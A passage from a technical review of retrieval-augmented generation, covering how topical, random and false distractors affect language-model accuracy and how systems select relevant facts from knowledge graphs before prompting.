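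If passages do harm because they resemble an answer, random passages should do little harm. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024) made the much stronger claim in *The Power of Noise* that adding random documents to a prompt improves accuracy by up to 35%.

The researchers tested four small models on Natural Questions, with short passages from Wikipedia. The prompt told the model to extract an answer of at most five tokens from the documents, or to reply "NO-RES" if none contained it. The software cut off every reply after 15 tokens. The researchers compressed the models to 4 bits per weight to save memory.

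Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, repeated the experiments with two of the models. With the original settings they got nearly the original results. These are their accuracies for Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), with the gold passage placed right before the question:

| Passages added to the gold passage | Topical distractors | Random passages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.5% | 56.5% |
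| 1 | 42.8% | 48.8% |
| 4 | 37.8% | 52.0% |
| 10 | 37.1% | 55.9% |
| 14 | 41.4% | 58.7% |
| 18 | 37.9% | 56.2% |

Distractors on the same topic as the question lowered accuracy a lot. Random passages lowered it at first, but with 14 of them it was about 2 points above the starting score. The other model, MPT, gained more, going from 18.1% with the gold passage alone to 26.8% with six random passages added. But MPT evidently has some other problem, since it got about four in five questions wrong even when given only the passage containing the answer.

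The 35% figure is a relative gain, and gains of that size appear in a different experiment, where random passages were added to ordinary search results. In the reproduction, Llama 2 scored 18.7% with four retrieved passages and 26.1% with 15 random ones added, which is a gain of 7.4 percentage points, or a relative gain of 40% from a low starting score.

Mazuryk and colleagues then changed the settings to find out where the gain came from. They first ran newer models with the original prompt and no compression. Mistral, Falcon 3 and Qwen2.5 all lost accuracy when random passages were added. Llama 3's accuracy appeared to rise from 14.6% with only the gold passage to 67.9% with 14 random passages added. But with only the gold passage, 73.6% of its replies contained placeholder text, such as a row of underscores followed by "extract max 5 tokens", and nearly all of those replies counted as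 wrong. Adding random passages somehow stopped the model from producing this text.

The later study changed the Llama 2 setup one step at a time. The original study had given the model the prompt as raw text, without the chat template, which is the formatting a chat model learns to expect around a user's message. Adding the template cut accuracy with the gold passage alone from 60.9% to 9.1%, because the model now began its replies with a polite introduction and often hit the 15-token limit before reaching the answer. Raising the limit to 100 tokens brought accuracy back to 54.7%, and adding 14 random passages still raised it to 68.9%. But with the gold passage alone, about half of the wrong replies contained "NO-RES", an option given in the instructions. Removing that option and the five-token rule from the instructions raised accuracy with the gold passage alone to 81.3%, and adding random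 passages now lowered it.

The same final settings removed the gain from every model:

| Model | Original prompt: gold only | Original prompt: with 14 random | Revised prompt: gold only | Revised prompt: with 14 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 60.9% | 61.0% | 81.3% | 78.9% |
| Llama 3 | 14.6% | 67.9% | 87.0% | 85.1% |
| Mistral | 75.9% | 72.4% | 85.7% | 84.4% |
| Falcon 3 | 71.3% | 68.6% | 85.7% | 83.2% |
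| Qwen2.5 | 59.6% | 52.3% | 87.1% | 86.8% |

Most of the reported benefit therefore came from a prompt that hurt the model's performance when it had only the gold passage. A second revised prompt, which let the model reply that it was unsure, gave lower scores overall and left one small exception, in which Qwen2.5 rose from 76.1% to 78.4%.

Compression is harder to rule out as a cause. Mazuryk and colleagues write that the effect persists without compression, which is true of MPT. But in the same comparison, uncompressed Llama 2 fell from 60.9% to 53.6% with 14 random passages, while the compressed version rose slightly.

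Only one part of the original claim still holds, that random passages do little harm. With the first revised prompt, adding 14 of them lowered scores by 0.2 to 2.6 points. The reproduction didn't repeat the experiment with ordinary search results under the new settings, so nobody has directly retested the largest gains. But they came from the same model, prompt and token limit as the other gains, and probably have the same explanation.

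### Sorting noise into harmful and helpful kinds

A second study also reports benefits from noise. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp*, built a benchmark called NoiserBench around seven kinds of noise. One kind consists of false premises in the question itself. The other six can be added to a prompt that contains the gold passage, and the models then choose among the correct answer, two wrong ones and "Uncertain". These are average accuracies over seven datasets:

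| Content of the prompt | Llama3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No passages | 51.6% | 43.0% |
| Gold passage only | 86.6% | 86.5% |
| With false statements supporting a wrong answer | 45.6% | 34.0% |
| With topical distractors | 85.4% | 83.7% |
| With spelling errors | 84.0% | 83.8% |
| With off-topic passages | 88.7% | 86.6% |
| With web links or code mixed in | 86.9% | 88.1% |
| With strings of unconnected words | 89.9% | 88.1% |

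Wu and colleagues call the first three kinds of noise harmful and the last three beneficial. The false statements did the most harm, leaving both models less accurate than they were with no passages at all. The other kinds of noise raised or lowered average accuracy by about 3 points or less.

Adding meaningless strings such as "history transform cover managed that hand black" raised average accuracy across eight models on one dataset from 72.2% to 79.7%, but most of the gain came from one model, Llama2-13B, which rose from 29.3% to 72.3%. The other seven gained 2.4 points on average. Llama2-13B's initial score was close to chance on a question with four options, even though the gold passage was in the prompt. This looks like the failures that Mazuryk and colleagues found, where a model has the answer but doesn't give it in the expected form.

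Wu and colleagues suggest that the noise leads to clearer reasoning and more standard answer formats. They compared 100 outputs per dataset by hand and judged the reasoning clearer with noise in 37 cases and without it in 31. For format, the counts were 26 and 23. These differences are too small to explain much. Several models gained 2 or 3 points, so the effect may be real, but adding gibberish to a prompt is not a safe way to improve results.

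### True facts about the wrong thing

Many topical distractors are true statements that don't apply to the question, like the 2007 date for One Piece. In *MISLEADQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested how often such statements mislead a model that already knows the answer. One group of their 959 multiple-choice questions asks for a US state's minimum wage on a particular date. Each question has three short statements. The gold statement gives the correct wage. The out-of-scope statement truthfully gives the wage for another year or another state. The false statement gives that other figure as the answer to the question, so it supports the same wrong option.

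The six models were Qwen3 in three sizes (8, 14 and 32 billion parameters), Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B. For each one, Wang and colleagues counted only questions that it had answered correctly closed-book, and recorded how often it switched to the wrong option that the statement supported:

| Added statement | By itself | With the gold statement before it | With the gold statement after it |
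|---|---|---|---|
| True but out of scope | 29.3% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| False | 75.4% | 3.9% | 38.1% |

A true statement about the wrong thing did much less damage than a false one, and almost none when the gold statement was also present. This is partly because the irrelevant statement doesn't contradict the gold one. A model given the wages for both 2015 and 2016 only has to pick the right year. The short statements also made this easier because they named the date or place explicitly, which a long retrieved passage may not do.

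OLMo raised the average to 29.3% by switching its answer on 72.8% of its questions, while the other five models averaged 20.6%. Lucky guesses also inflate the average, since a model that guessed correctly has no knowledge to keep it from switching. In a subset of 200 questions, counting only those that a model got right under three different orderings of the options reduced the rate from 27.7% to 18.4%.

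The kind of mismatch seems to matter a lot. Statements about a different entity with the same name misled the models 73.6% of the time, while mismatched locations in one group of questions misled them only 7.6% of the time. The questions came from different datasets, so their wording may explain some of the difference. Still, confusion between namesakes is a particular concern for knowledge graphs that don't separate a word's meanings, such as ConceptNet.

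Wang and colleagues also asked the models whether each out-of-scope statement applied to the question. The models correctly answered no only 62.4% of the time. Even when they did, they chose the wrong option in 20.3% of cases when answering the question itself.

Instructing the models to use only applicable context, and otherwise to abstain, cut the switches caused by out-of-scope statements from 29.3% to 15.1%. But correct answers also fell, from 56.8% to 7.0%, because the models declined most of the questions, as instructed. With only the gold statement in the prompt, the instruction lowered accuracy from 98.7% to 91.3%. A filter or prompt that reduces wrong answers can therefore make a system less useful, and a test that reports only the error rate won't show this.

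### Similar and random documents of equal length

In *MUDDLE*, Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of similar and random distractors on commercial models, using whole documents. Each of their 270 questions is answered in one source document, to which they added two or four distractors of 10 to 40 pages each. The similar distractors share the source's topic but don't contain the answer, and the random ones are similar distractors taken from other questions. This keeps the two sets roughly equal in length, so a difference in accuracy should come mainly from the topic.

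| Model | Source only | With 2 similar | With 2 random | With 4 similar | With 4 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 76.3% | 73.7% | 76.7% | 70.7% | 74.8% |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 73.3% | 71.1% | 72.2% | 72.6% | 71.1% |
| grok-4.3 | 74.4% | 73.3% | 72.6% | 68.2% | 70.7% |

gpt-5-mini scored 3 points lower with two similar documents than with two random ones, and 4 points lower with four. The combined difference is statistically significant (p = 0.016). Gemini's score barely changed with either kind. Grok lost 6 points with four similar documents, but it scored slightly higher with two similar documents than with two random ones.

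These effects are small and come from a single run. The 5.6-point drop for gpt-5-mini with four similar documents is a net loss of 15 questions. Prompt length could explain part of the gap, because the prompts with similar documents were longer than those with random ones, by 11% at the median with two documents and 6% with four. But random documents did gpt-5-mini little harm even when they more than doubled the length of the prompt, and the direction of the effects agrees with the earlier studies.

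### Are stronger models distracted less?

Larger models do better in some of these experiments. Amiraz and colleagues found that the 3-billion-parameter version of each model family was easier to distract than the larger versions. Within the Llama family, a hard distractor lowered the 3B model's score by 11.1 points, the 8B model's by 6.7 and the 70B model's by 5.9. Each model was tested on passages that were hard for that model, so the similar drops for the 8B and 70B models show that size mostly makes such passages rarer and doesn't remove the problem.

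The MISLEADQA results point the other way. Out-of-scope statements misled Qwen3-8B on 18.3% of its questions, the 14B version on 17.4% and the 32B version on 24.6%. For false statements, the rates rose with size, from 63.7% to 70.9% to 85.4%. The larger models may rely more on what is in the prompt. The comparison isn't quite fair to the larger models, because each model had its own set of questions, and the 32B model was compressed and had initially answered more questions correctly. Wang and colleagues also switched off Qwen3's "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons before it answers.

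Reasoning doesn't appear to solve the problem either. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) ran all its models at high reasoning effort on questions about facts that change over time. The prompts mixed the right documents with outdated and irrelevant ones and, in the hardest versions, fabricated ones. None of the methods it compared matched the accuracy that models reached with the right documents alone, even when a reasoning model filtered the documents first.

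Most of this evidence does not cover the strongest models of late 2026. Wang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to check their questions for errors but tested neither, and MUDDLE tests the cheaper gpt-5-mini and gemini-3.5-flash. The small losses in MUDDLE suggest that current commercial models handle a few irrelevant documents fairly well. It is less clear how they handle a nearly relevant document that offers a convincing wrong answer.

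### Number and position

The first few hard distractors seem to do most of the harm. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) tested this on four question-answering datasets by varying the share of hard distractors in a prompt and filling the rest with easy or random ones. This changed the relevance of the added text but not its amount. Across models and datasets, the first 10% of hard distractors generally caused a disproportionate share of the total performance loss.

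The reproduction by Mazuryk and colleagues shows a similar pattern. With the original prompt, one topical distractor lowered Llama 2's accuracy by 13.6 points, and adding nine more lowered it by only another 5.7. If this holds more widely, a relevance filter that removes most of the hard distractors but leaves one or two may recover little of the lost accuracy. In the HotpotQA test by Kukreja and colleagues, however, two unhelpful paragraphs did no harm, and the losses came with four and eight.

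The position of the gold passage can matter as much as the number of irrelevant ones. When Mazuryk and colleagues combined the gold passage with 14 random ones, Llama 2 answered correctly 58.7% of the time when the gold passage was next to the question, 35.5% when it was at the far end and 33.7% when it was in the middle. These figures come from the original, flawed prompt, and the later tests always kept the gold passage next to the question.

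In MISLEADQA, a false statement misled the models about ten times as often when it came before the gold statement as when it came after. The prompt put the question first, so the models may have given the most weight to the statement nearest the question, or they may have favoured whichever statement came first. Under either explanation, a prompt that starts with the question and then lists search results in rank order puts the top result in the most influential position. When that result is irrelevant, it also tends to be the most distracting one.

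## Selecting relevant facts from a knowledge graph

Most systems that use a knowledge graph select facts in five steps. They choose a graph, match the text to concepts in it, expand from those concepts to nearby ones, score the results, and cut whatever scores too low. The order matters because only facts found in the earlier steps can be scored.

### Choosing the graph

A small, specialised graph returns fewer irrelevant facts than a large general one, but it is also more likely to lack the fact the task needs. To choose a graph, Wang and colleagues tested one system with three different graphs on science sentence pairs. The system scored 88.6% on the development set with ConceptNet, 87.6% with WordNet and 87.3% with DBpedia. ConceptNet also matched more concepts in an average sentence than DBpedia did, 9 compared with 6. Later NLI systems used ConceptNet partly because of this comparison,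 although the differences are small and come from a single dataset.

When a specialised graph does cover the subject, a model may need fewer facts from it than from a general one. *ExBERT* (Gajbhiye, Al Moubayed and Bradley, 2021) used the same science pairs to compare ConceptNet with Aristo Tuple, a much smaller graph of 294,000 science facts. The model did best with 15 facts from ConceptNet, but it needed only 7 from Aristo Tuple to score slightly higher.

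If no suitable graph exists, a language model can extract triples from a collection of documents. The resulting graph covers the right subject, but extraction misses some facts and doesn't standardise names. *SHREK* (Syahfaril, Doan and Joshi, 2026) addresses the naming problem by linking any two entities whose text embeddings (vectors that represent meaning) are nearly identical, such as "US" and "United States".

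### Matching text to concepts

The early NLI systems look for the longest stretch of text that is also the name of a concept. This method is quick and usually finds a match in ConceptNet, but it can't distinguish a farmer's "field" from a field of study.

WordNet lists a word's senses separately, but a lookup that ignores which sense is meant can merge them again. KIM, a system by Chen and colleagues, counts two words as synonyms if they share any synset. One of their examples is "felicitous" and "good", which do overlap in one sense. But KIM gives the pair the full synonym score in every sentence, including one about good soup, where that sense doesn't apply.

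Word forms also cause problems, because ConceptNet has separate nodes for "waves" and "wave", with different edges. In an example from *Path-Based Contextualization of Knowledge Graphs for Textual Entailment* (Fadnis, Talamadupula and colleagues, 2019), the shortest path from "waves" to "ocean" goes through "surf" and then "wave". Reducing each word to its dictionary form first, as Chen and colleagues do, would avoid this detour.

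ExBERT matches words to concepts more loosely. It removes very common words such as "the", then retrieves every triple whose first concept contains one of the remaining words. For "speaking", it finds (public speaking, IsA, speaking). This catches phrases that an exact match would miss, but it leaves many more triples for the scoring step to remove.

Questions about named people and works need a different method. SHREK uses a language model to list the names in the question, because a standard name-recognition program missed the titles of songs, albums and films. It then compares each name with every entity in the graph, by embedding similarity and shared letters, and uses up to ten of the best matches as starting points. The right entity was missing from these for 25% of the questions in a validation set. If nothing matches, SHREK returns nothing, which happened on 53 of 293 questions about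 long stories.

### Expanding to nearby concepts

The simplest option is to keep only the concepts that the sentences mention. Wang and colleagues chose this rule after comparing several, because larger graphs didn't improve the combined text-and-graph model. Leaving the graph unexpanded adds little noise, but it can't supply an unmentioned concept that links the two sentences. One-hop expansion can, but it causes the explosive growth that the same researchers measured.

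Another way to limit growth is to use a fixed list of relations, such as the five that KIM's features are based on. KIM also ignores broader and narrower terms more than eight steps apart. The list still covers about 5.4 million word pairs in WordNet, of which about 3.7 million share a broader term, as "dog" and "wolf" do, and only 6,617 are opposites.

Chen and colleagues extended this list to 15 relations, including those between parts and wholes, and found no further gain. Deleting a random share of the word pairs lowered accuracy, most clearly when the model had little training data, so the listed facts helped on average. The kitchen-game agent also selects facts by relation type, keeping only links between objects and containers. This approach requires someone to know in advance which relations a task needs.

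KIM also adjusts these facts to the sentence. For premise word $i$ it computes

$$\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, r_{ij},$$

where $r_{ij}$ contains the five features for that word and hypothesis word $j$, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight with which the model aligns the two. A relation between words that the model doesn't align therefore counts for little. The fixed bonus that KIM adds to the alignment score of related words also shrinks as training data grow. Its best value was 20 with 0.8% of the training set and 0.2 with all of it.

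Expansion fails when it starts from the wrong concept or the graph lacks a link. Syahfaril and colleagues measured the combined effect in SHREK on 500 questions that each need several passages. SHREK searches outward from the matched entities and collects the passages that the graph's triples came from. For 31.6% of the questions, this collection lacked at least one needed passage. Their data don't distinguish bad starting points from missing entities or links, but in all these cases no scoring method could have recovered the missing passages.

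### Scoring by connections

One way to judge a concept is by how it connects to the concepts in the text. Wang and colleagues used the simplest such rule. To keep their graphs small, they added a concept only if it lay on a two-step path between two concepts that the sentence already mentioned.

Their rule treats the premise and the hypothesis separately, so it can miss a concept that connects one to the other. If the premise mentions a farmer and the hypothesis a person, "worker" might link them, but the rule adds it only if it also connects two concepts within one sentence. The rule also doesn't rank concepts, so a generic concept that connects almost anything counts as much as a specific one.

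Fadnis and colleagues pair every concept in the premise with every concept in the hypothesis. For each pair, they use Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method, to find the path with the lowest total weight in the knowledge graph. For "Waves are caused by wind" and "Winds causes most ocean waves", three concepts in one sentence and four in the other make 12 pairs. The concepts and relations along the 12 paths become the model's external knowledge.

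The path with the lowest total weight is chosen, and they tried three formulas for weighting the edges. The first gives every edge a weight of 1, so it favours the path with the fewest edges. The second uses the share of a concept's outgoing edges that have the same relation. If a concept has two IsA edges and one AtLocation edge, each IsA edge has a weight of 0.67 and the AtLocation edge has a weight of 0.33, which favours the rarer relation.

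The third formula also takes into account how common a relation is in the whole graph:

$$c = \frac{\text{share of the concept's edges with this relation}}{\log\left(N / n_r\right)},$$

where $N$ is the number of concepts and $n_r$ is the number that have an outgoing edge with relation $r$. Suppose that a graph has a million concepts, and that 100,000 of them have an IsA edge but only 1,000 have an AtLocation edge. With natural logarithms, the costs become 0.29 and 0.05. The IsA edge is now six times as expensive as the other, instead of twice.

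These formulas reward rarity, which is only loosely related to relevance. The second and third can also favour paths through well-connected, generic concepts, because a concept with many kinds of outgoing edges has some with low shares, while a concept's only outgoing edge has a share of 1, the highest possible. In the experiments, none of the three formulas was clearly better than the others.

### Personalized PageRank, worked by hand

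Kapanipathi and colleagues score every concept in the one-hop graph with Personalized PageRank. Their system, KES, treats the concepts mentioned in either sentence as seeds. The method imagines someone walking through the graph. At each step, the walker returns to a random seed with probability $\alpha$, and otherwise follows a random edge from the current concept. A concept's score is the share of time that the walker spends there in the long run, which satisfies

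$$R = (1-\alpha)AR + \alpha p.$$

Here $R$ is the list of scores, and $A$ contains the probabilities of moving from one concept to another. The entry of $p$ is $1/|S|$ for each of the $|S|$ seeds and 0 for every other concept.

A small graph, made up for illustration, shows how this works. The seeds are "farmer" and "person", and the edges are farmer–worker, person–worker and farmer–dairy. With $\alpha = 0.2$, each seed receives $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$ from the walker's returns. "Farmer" has two neighbours and passes half of its score to each, while "dairy" has only one neighbour and passes all of it back. Writing $F$, $W$, $P$ and $D$ for the scores of farmer, worker, person and dairy gives four equations:

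$$\begin{aligned}
F &= 0.8\left(\tfrac{W}{2} + D\right) + 0.1\\
W &= 0.8\left(\tfrac{F}{2} + P\right)\\
P &= 0.8 \cdot \tfrac{W}{2} + 0.1\\
D &= 0.8 \cdot \tfrac{F}{2}
\end{aligned}$$

KES divides the solutions by the highest score and removes every concept below a threshold $\theta$, except for the seeds, which always stay. With $\theta = 0.6$ the result is:

| Concept | Score | Divided by the highest | Outcome |
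|---|---|---|---|
| farmer | 0.331 | 1.00 | Kept (seed) |
| worker | 0.312 | 0.94 | Kept |
| person | 0.225 | 0.68 | Kept (seed) |
| dairy | 0.132 | 0.40 | Dropped |

"Worker" scores high because it receives visits from both seeds. "Dairy" is just as close to "farmer" but leads nowhere else.

The last equation also explains why the method removes so much. A neighbour that links only to the seed gets $(1-\alpha)/n$ of the seed's score, where $n$ is the seed's number of neighbours. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and five neighbours, that is 0.16, which is below 0.2, the lowest threshold that Kapanipathi and colleagues tried. With 1,000 neighbours, it is less than 0.001. The method therefore keeps mostly concepts that have several connections within the graph.

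The effect of a given threshold depends on $\alpha$, because $\alpha$ changes the scores. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 in the same example, "worker" falls to 0.69 and "dairy" to 0.25. A threshold of 0.8 would keep "worker" with the earlier $\alpha$ but drop it with this one.

Missing links affect the scores directly. Without the edge between "person" and "worker", "worker" would score the same as "dairy", and a cutoff of 0.6 would remove both.

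The scores of concepts from the wrong sense of a word are harder to predict. If "field" is a seed, concepts such as "physics" and "science" may link to both "field" and each other, which raises their scores. Other seeds such as "farmer" and "plough" bring the walker back towards agriculture, but a short sentence may have few such seeds.

PageRank also uses only the concepts a sentence mentions. Swapping the premise and the hypothesis therefore changes neither the seeds nor the selected graph, even though "a farmer is working" entails "a person is working" but not the reverse. In *QA-GNN*, Yasunaga, Ren and colleagues (2021) likewise criticize several graph-based scores for working "without reflecting the QA context", meaning the question and a possible answer.

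### Scoring by meaning

Another option is to compare a fact's text with the text of the case. ExBERT turns each candidate triple into a sentence, such as "public speaking is a speaking", runs it through BERT and averages the word vectors. It does the same for every group of two, three and four neighbouring words in the premise, and for the whole premise. For each group and for the whole premise, it keeps the triple with the highest cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It then removes duplicates and repeats the process for the hypothesis.

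A premise of $n$ tokens produces $(n-1)+(n-2)+(n-3)+1 = 3n-5$ choices, or 19 for a premise of eight tokens. Short groups of tokens let a fact match one detail of a sentence, even if the fact has little to do with the rest. For the premise "Four boys are about to be hit by an approaching wave" and a hypothesis about a wave crashing on them, useful facts include (wave, RelatedTo, crash) and (crash, IsA, hit).

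BERT computes a word's vector from the whole sentence, so "field" gets a different vector in a sentence about wheat than in one about physics. This should help the method distinguish word senses. But the method selects the closest triple for every group of words, even when nothing in the graph is relevant.

QA-GNN, which answers multiple-choice questions, asks a language model for a relevance score instead. It starts with the concepts in the question and in one answer option, and collects everything on short paths between them. For each concept $v$ it appends the concept's name to the question and answer $z$, and calculates

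$$\rho_v = f_{\text{head}}\left(f_{\text{enc}}([\text{text}(z); \text{text}(v)])\right),$$

which is the probability that the model assigns to the name in that context. The encoder $f_{\text{enc}}$ turns the text into a vector, and $f_{\text{head}}$ turns the vector into a probability. In one example, the irrelevant concepts include "holiday" and "river bank", which are off the topic, and "human" and "place", which are too general to help. A graph score could easily rank the last two highly because they connect to so much.

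QA-GNN keeps the 200 highest-scoring concepts and gives their scores to the graph network, which uses them to set its attention weights. Adding the scores as an input raised accuracy on the development set of CommonsenseQA, a collection of everyday questions, from 75.6% to 76.5%. On a separate test set, the gain was larger for questions with more than ten matched entities (from 71.5% to 73.5%) than for the others (from 72.8% to 73.4%).

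Much of this gain probably comes from weighting concepts rather than removing them. For questions with ten entities or fewer, the graphs contained 90 concepts on average, so most of these graphs can't have reached the limit of 200. A model that weights concepts well may not need to drop many.

QA-GNN's relevance score takes a lot of computation because the language model has to process each concept again for each answer option. *SmoGVLM* (2026), which describes a model for answering questions about images, reports a selection method that is about ten times as fast as QA-GNN's and selects triples more similar to the correct answers.

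### Where to cut

The last step turns scores into a decision. In KES, the choice of threshold changes the size of the graph a lot. This table gives the average number of concepts that it adds to those already mentioned in a sentence pair:

| Threshold | SciTail | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10.1 | 19.8 | 16.2 |
| 0.4 | 7.5 | 8.2 | 6.5 |
| 0.6 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| 0.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
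| Concepts mentioned in the text | 17.7 | 11.5 | 17.5 |

On SNLI, raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.8 cuts the number of added concepts from 19.8 to 3.2. These concepts from the graph outnumber those from the sentences at 0.2 but make up just over a fifth of the total at 0.8.

Kapanipathi and colleagues had planned to fix one threshold for each dataset, but got better results by tuning it for each model as well. These are the values they chose for four text models:

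| Text model combined with the graph | SciTail | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| match-LSTM | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| match-LSTM with BERT | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| HBMP | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Decomposable attention | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

On SciTail, two models did best with the loosest threshold and one with the strictest. Some of this variation may be chance, since one of the four settings will always score highest. But there is no sign of a threshold that suits every system, so a new system needs its own tuning.

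The path-based method discards paths that exceed a maximum length. When Fadnis and colleagues used every path, some of them 21 steps long, the graph did not significantly improve results. They then tuned the maximum length between 2 and 5 steps, and the best value again varied with the dataset and the cost formula.

Fadnis and colleagues also write that their paths bring in less noise than KES, with 13.7 concepts per SciTail pair against 33.3, but they seem to have swapped KES's concept and edge counts. At a threshold of 0.6, KES adds 4.35 concepts to the 17.74 in the text, which makes 22.09, exactly the figure they give for KES's edges. If their own 13.7 includes only added concepts, as the phrase "brings in" suggests, their method adds about three times as many as KES.

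A threshold lets the number of facts vary from case to case and can select none at all, which is right when the graph contains nothing relevant. A fixed number of facts makes the input length predictable, but lets in poor facts when there are too few good ones. Setting a limit for each concept stops one popular concept from taking all the places. *GraphMERT* (2025) uses such a limit to choose medical facts when building a new graph. It first excludes relations judged useless, then keeps the 40 triples for each entity that are most similar to the source text.

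### Selecting triples for a prompt

Now that language models can read triples in a prompt, a selector no longer has to produce a graph for a specially trained network, and the model can read a few hundred triples at once. The simplest current method ranks triples by their similarity to the question, as the Poseidon experiments did in 2023. *SGR* (2026) compares each triple's vector with the question's, much as a document retriever does, and keeps either the triples above a threshold or the $k$ best.

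Comparing the question with every triple in a large graph requires a vector for each triple. *BYOKG-RAG* (2025) avoids this by scoring each triple as the sum of the question's similarities to the triple's first concept, relation and second concept. It can compute one vector per concept and relation and reuse it across triples. But swapping the two concepts doesn't change the sum, so (Anna, parent of, Ben) and (Ben, parent of, Anna) get the same score.

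Many systems first restrict the candidate facts to those about neighbours of the entities in the question. *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering* (2026) drops this restriction because its graph is extracted from text, and the name in the question may not exactly match any entity in the graph. This avoids missing facts when the match fails, but it also lets in facts that are only superficially similar to the question.

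Selecting the triples most similar to the question works well when one triple contains the answer, but badly when the question needs a chain of triples. In *Simple Is Effective*, Li, Miao and Li (2024) tested this on WebQSP, a question set for the Freebase knowledge graph. They found that the 100 most similar triples contained 94% of the answers to one-step questions but only 25% for two-step questions. For example, to find where the author of "Lady Susan" was born, a system needs a triple about Jane Austen's birthplace, but that triple mentions neither the book nor the word "author".

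Their own system, SubgraphRAG, trains a small network to score triples. Its input consists of vectors for the question and for the three parts of the triple, plus numbers that encode where the triple lies in relation to the entities in the question. Those entities start with a value of 1 and all others with 0. In each round, every entity takes the average value of the entities whose edges point to it, and a second series of rounds follows the edges backwards:

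$$s_e^{(l+1)} = \mathrm{mean}\{s_{e'}^{(l)} : (e', \cdot, e) \in G\}.$$

In a graph with only the two triples (Lady Susan, written by, Jane Austen) and (Jane Austen, born in, Steventon), Austen receives the 1 in the first round and Steventon in the second. This gives the network the birthplace's distance from the book, which is two steps, and the direction of those steps. With 100 triples, SubgraphRAG retrieved 88% of the answers to two-step WebQSP questions. Adding Personalized PageRank scores didn't reliably improve retrieval, perhaps because the distance numbers already contain similar information.

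SubgraphRAG was built on the idea that the selector should be generous and leave the finer judgement to the language model. Newer evidence supports this, at least for strong models. Cattaneo, Luschi and Justus (2025), in *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs*, wrote a set of questions, GTSQA, for which they know exactly which triples each answer requires. They ran six selection methods on 1,622 test questions and gave the results to the same language model, GPT-5-mini:

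| Method | Triples retrieved | Share of needed triples found | Share of retrieved triples needed | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outside facts | 0 | – | – | 31.4% |
| Plan-on-Graph (language model explores the graph) | 3.7 | 36.1% | 37.1% | 41.7% |
| SR (predicts paths) | 72.9 | 30.2% | 3.4% | 51.8% |
| Think-on-Graph (language model explores the graph) | 8.0 | 32.8% | 7.0% | 53.0% |
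| Graph-Constrained Reasoning (predicts paths) | 6.5 | 40.7% | 27.2% | 56.6% |
| Reasoning on Graphs (predicts paths) | 72.2 | 54.7% | 24.0% | 67.5% |
| SubgraphRAG (scores each triple) | 199.6 | 79.1% | 1.3% | 78.2% |

SubgraphRAG answered the most questions of the six methods, even though nearly 99% of its triples were unnecessary. Plan-on-Graph had the smallest share of unnecessary triples, but it often stopped searching too early and answered the fewest questions. For GPT-5-mini, a missing fact evidently did more harm than many extra ones.

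This is compatible with the damage that distractors do in passages, because a triple names its subject and relation explicitly, which makes it easier to dismiss. Short out-of-scope statements likewise rarely misled models when the correct statement was also present. The methods also differ in more than the amount they retrieve. Four of the six were trained on GTSQA, while the two in which a language model explores the graph were not, and Graph-Constrained Reasoning could follow only two steps. The test supplied the correct starting entities, so it doesn't measure errors in matching entities.

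Smaller language models benefit less from extra triples. When Cattaneo and colleagues varied the number of triples from SubgraphRAG, weaker models stopped improving sooner, so the researchers advise against neglecting precision for such models. Even when extra triples help a model find more correct answers, they may lower its score on another measure. Li and colleagues raised the number of triples for GPT-4o-mini from 100 to 500, using questions from a second benchmark whose answers are in the graph. The share of questions with at least one correct answer rose from 70.0% to 72.8%, but a score that penalises invented answers fell from 64.2 to 62.8. *SmoGVLM*, which used a different kind of model, found that the similarity between the triples and the correct answers stopped increasing beyond about 200 triples.

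A trained selector also depends on the quality of its training examples. Most earlier datasets don't record which triples a question needs, so researchers used the shortest paths between the entities in the question and the answer. Cattaneo and colleagues give the example of a question about the canonization status of Gregory the Illuminator's grandchild. The correct path goes through Gregory's child and grandchild to "saint". But Gregory is also a saint, so the shortest path reaches the right answer directly from him, without identifying the grandchild. For questions that need four steps, only 13% of the triples on shortest paths were needed for the answer. Training SubgraphRAG on the correct triples instead raised the share of questions answered from 75.1% to 78.2%.

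A system can ask a language model to choose the triples, which avoids training a selector. The instructions in *Co-Evolving Graph and Text Memory for Training-Free Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) tell the model to keep a triple only if it helps to answer the question directly or forms a chain with another triple that the model keeps. For "What is the capital of France?" the model should keep (France, capital, Paris) and drop (France, borders, Germany). For a question about the spouse of the French president, it should keep both the triple that names the president and the one that names the spouse. *SemFlowRAG* (2026) likewise tells its filter to preserve "bridge facts", the intermediate links in a chain. These rules address the main weakness of similarity scores, but the model has to recognise a bridge before it has the answer.

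HippoRAG 2 (2025) uses a language model to select triples that match the question, then runs Personalized PageRank from them across the whole graph to rank passages for the prompt. SHREK searches only the neighbourhood of the entities in the question, without a language-model filter or PageRank. It uses a separate network to score two or three passages together as a chain.

SHREK averaged 48.2 over seven datasets on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, close to HippoRAG 2's 49.3. The gap was much wider on 2WikiMultihopQA, where many questions depend on indirect links. SHREK found 80.7% of the needed passages and HippoRAG 2 found 90.2%. Syahfaril and colleagues attribute this to passages outside the neighbourhood that SHREK searches. They removed the filter, the whole-graph search and a backup search by text similarity all at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the filter's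 effect.

They also tested a method that retrieves the shortest path between matching triples, similar to the paths that Fadnis and colleagues used for NLI. It found only 53.5% of the needed passages on the same dataset, because a single path often can't cover all the evidence a question requires.

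## Filtering retrieved passages before the model reads them

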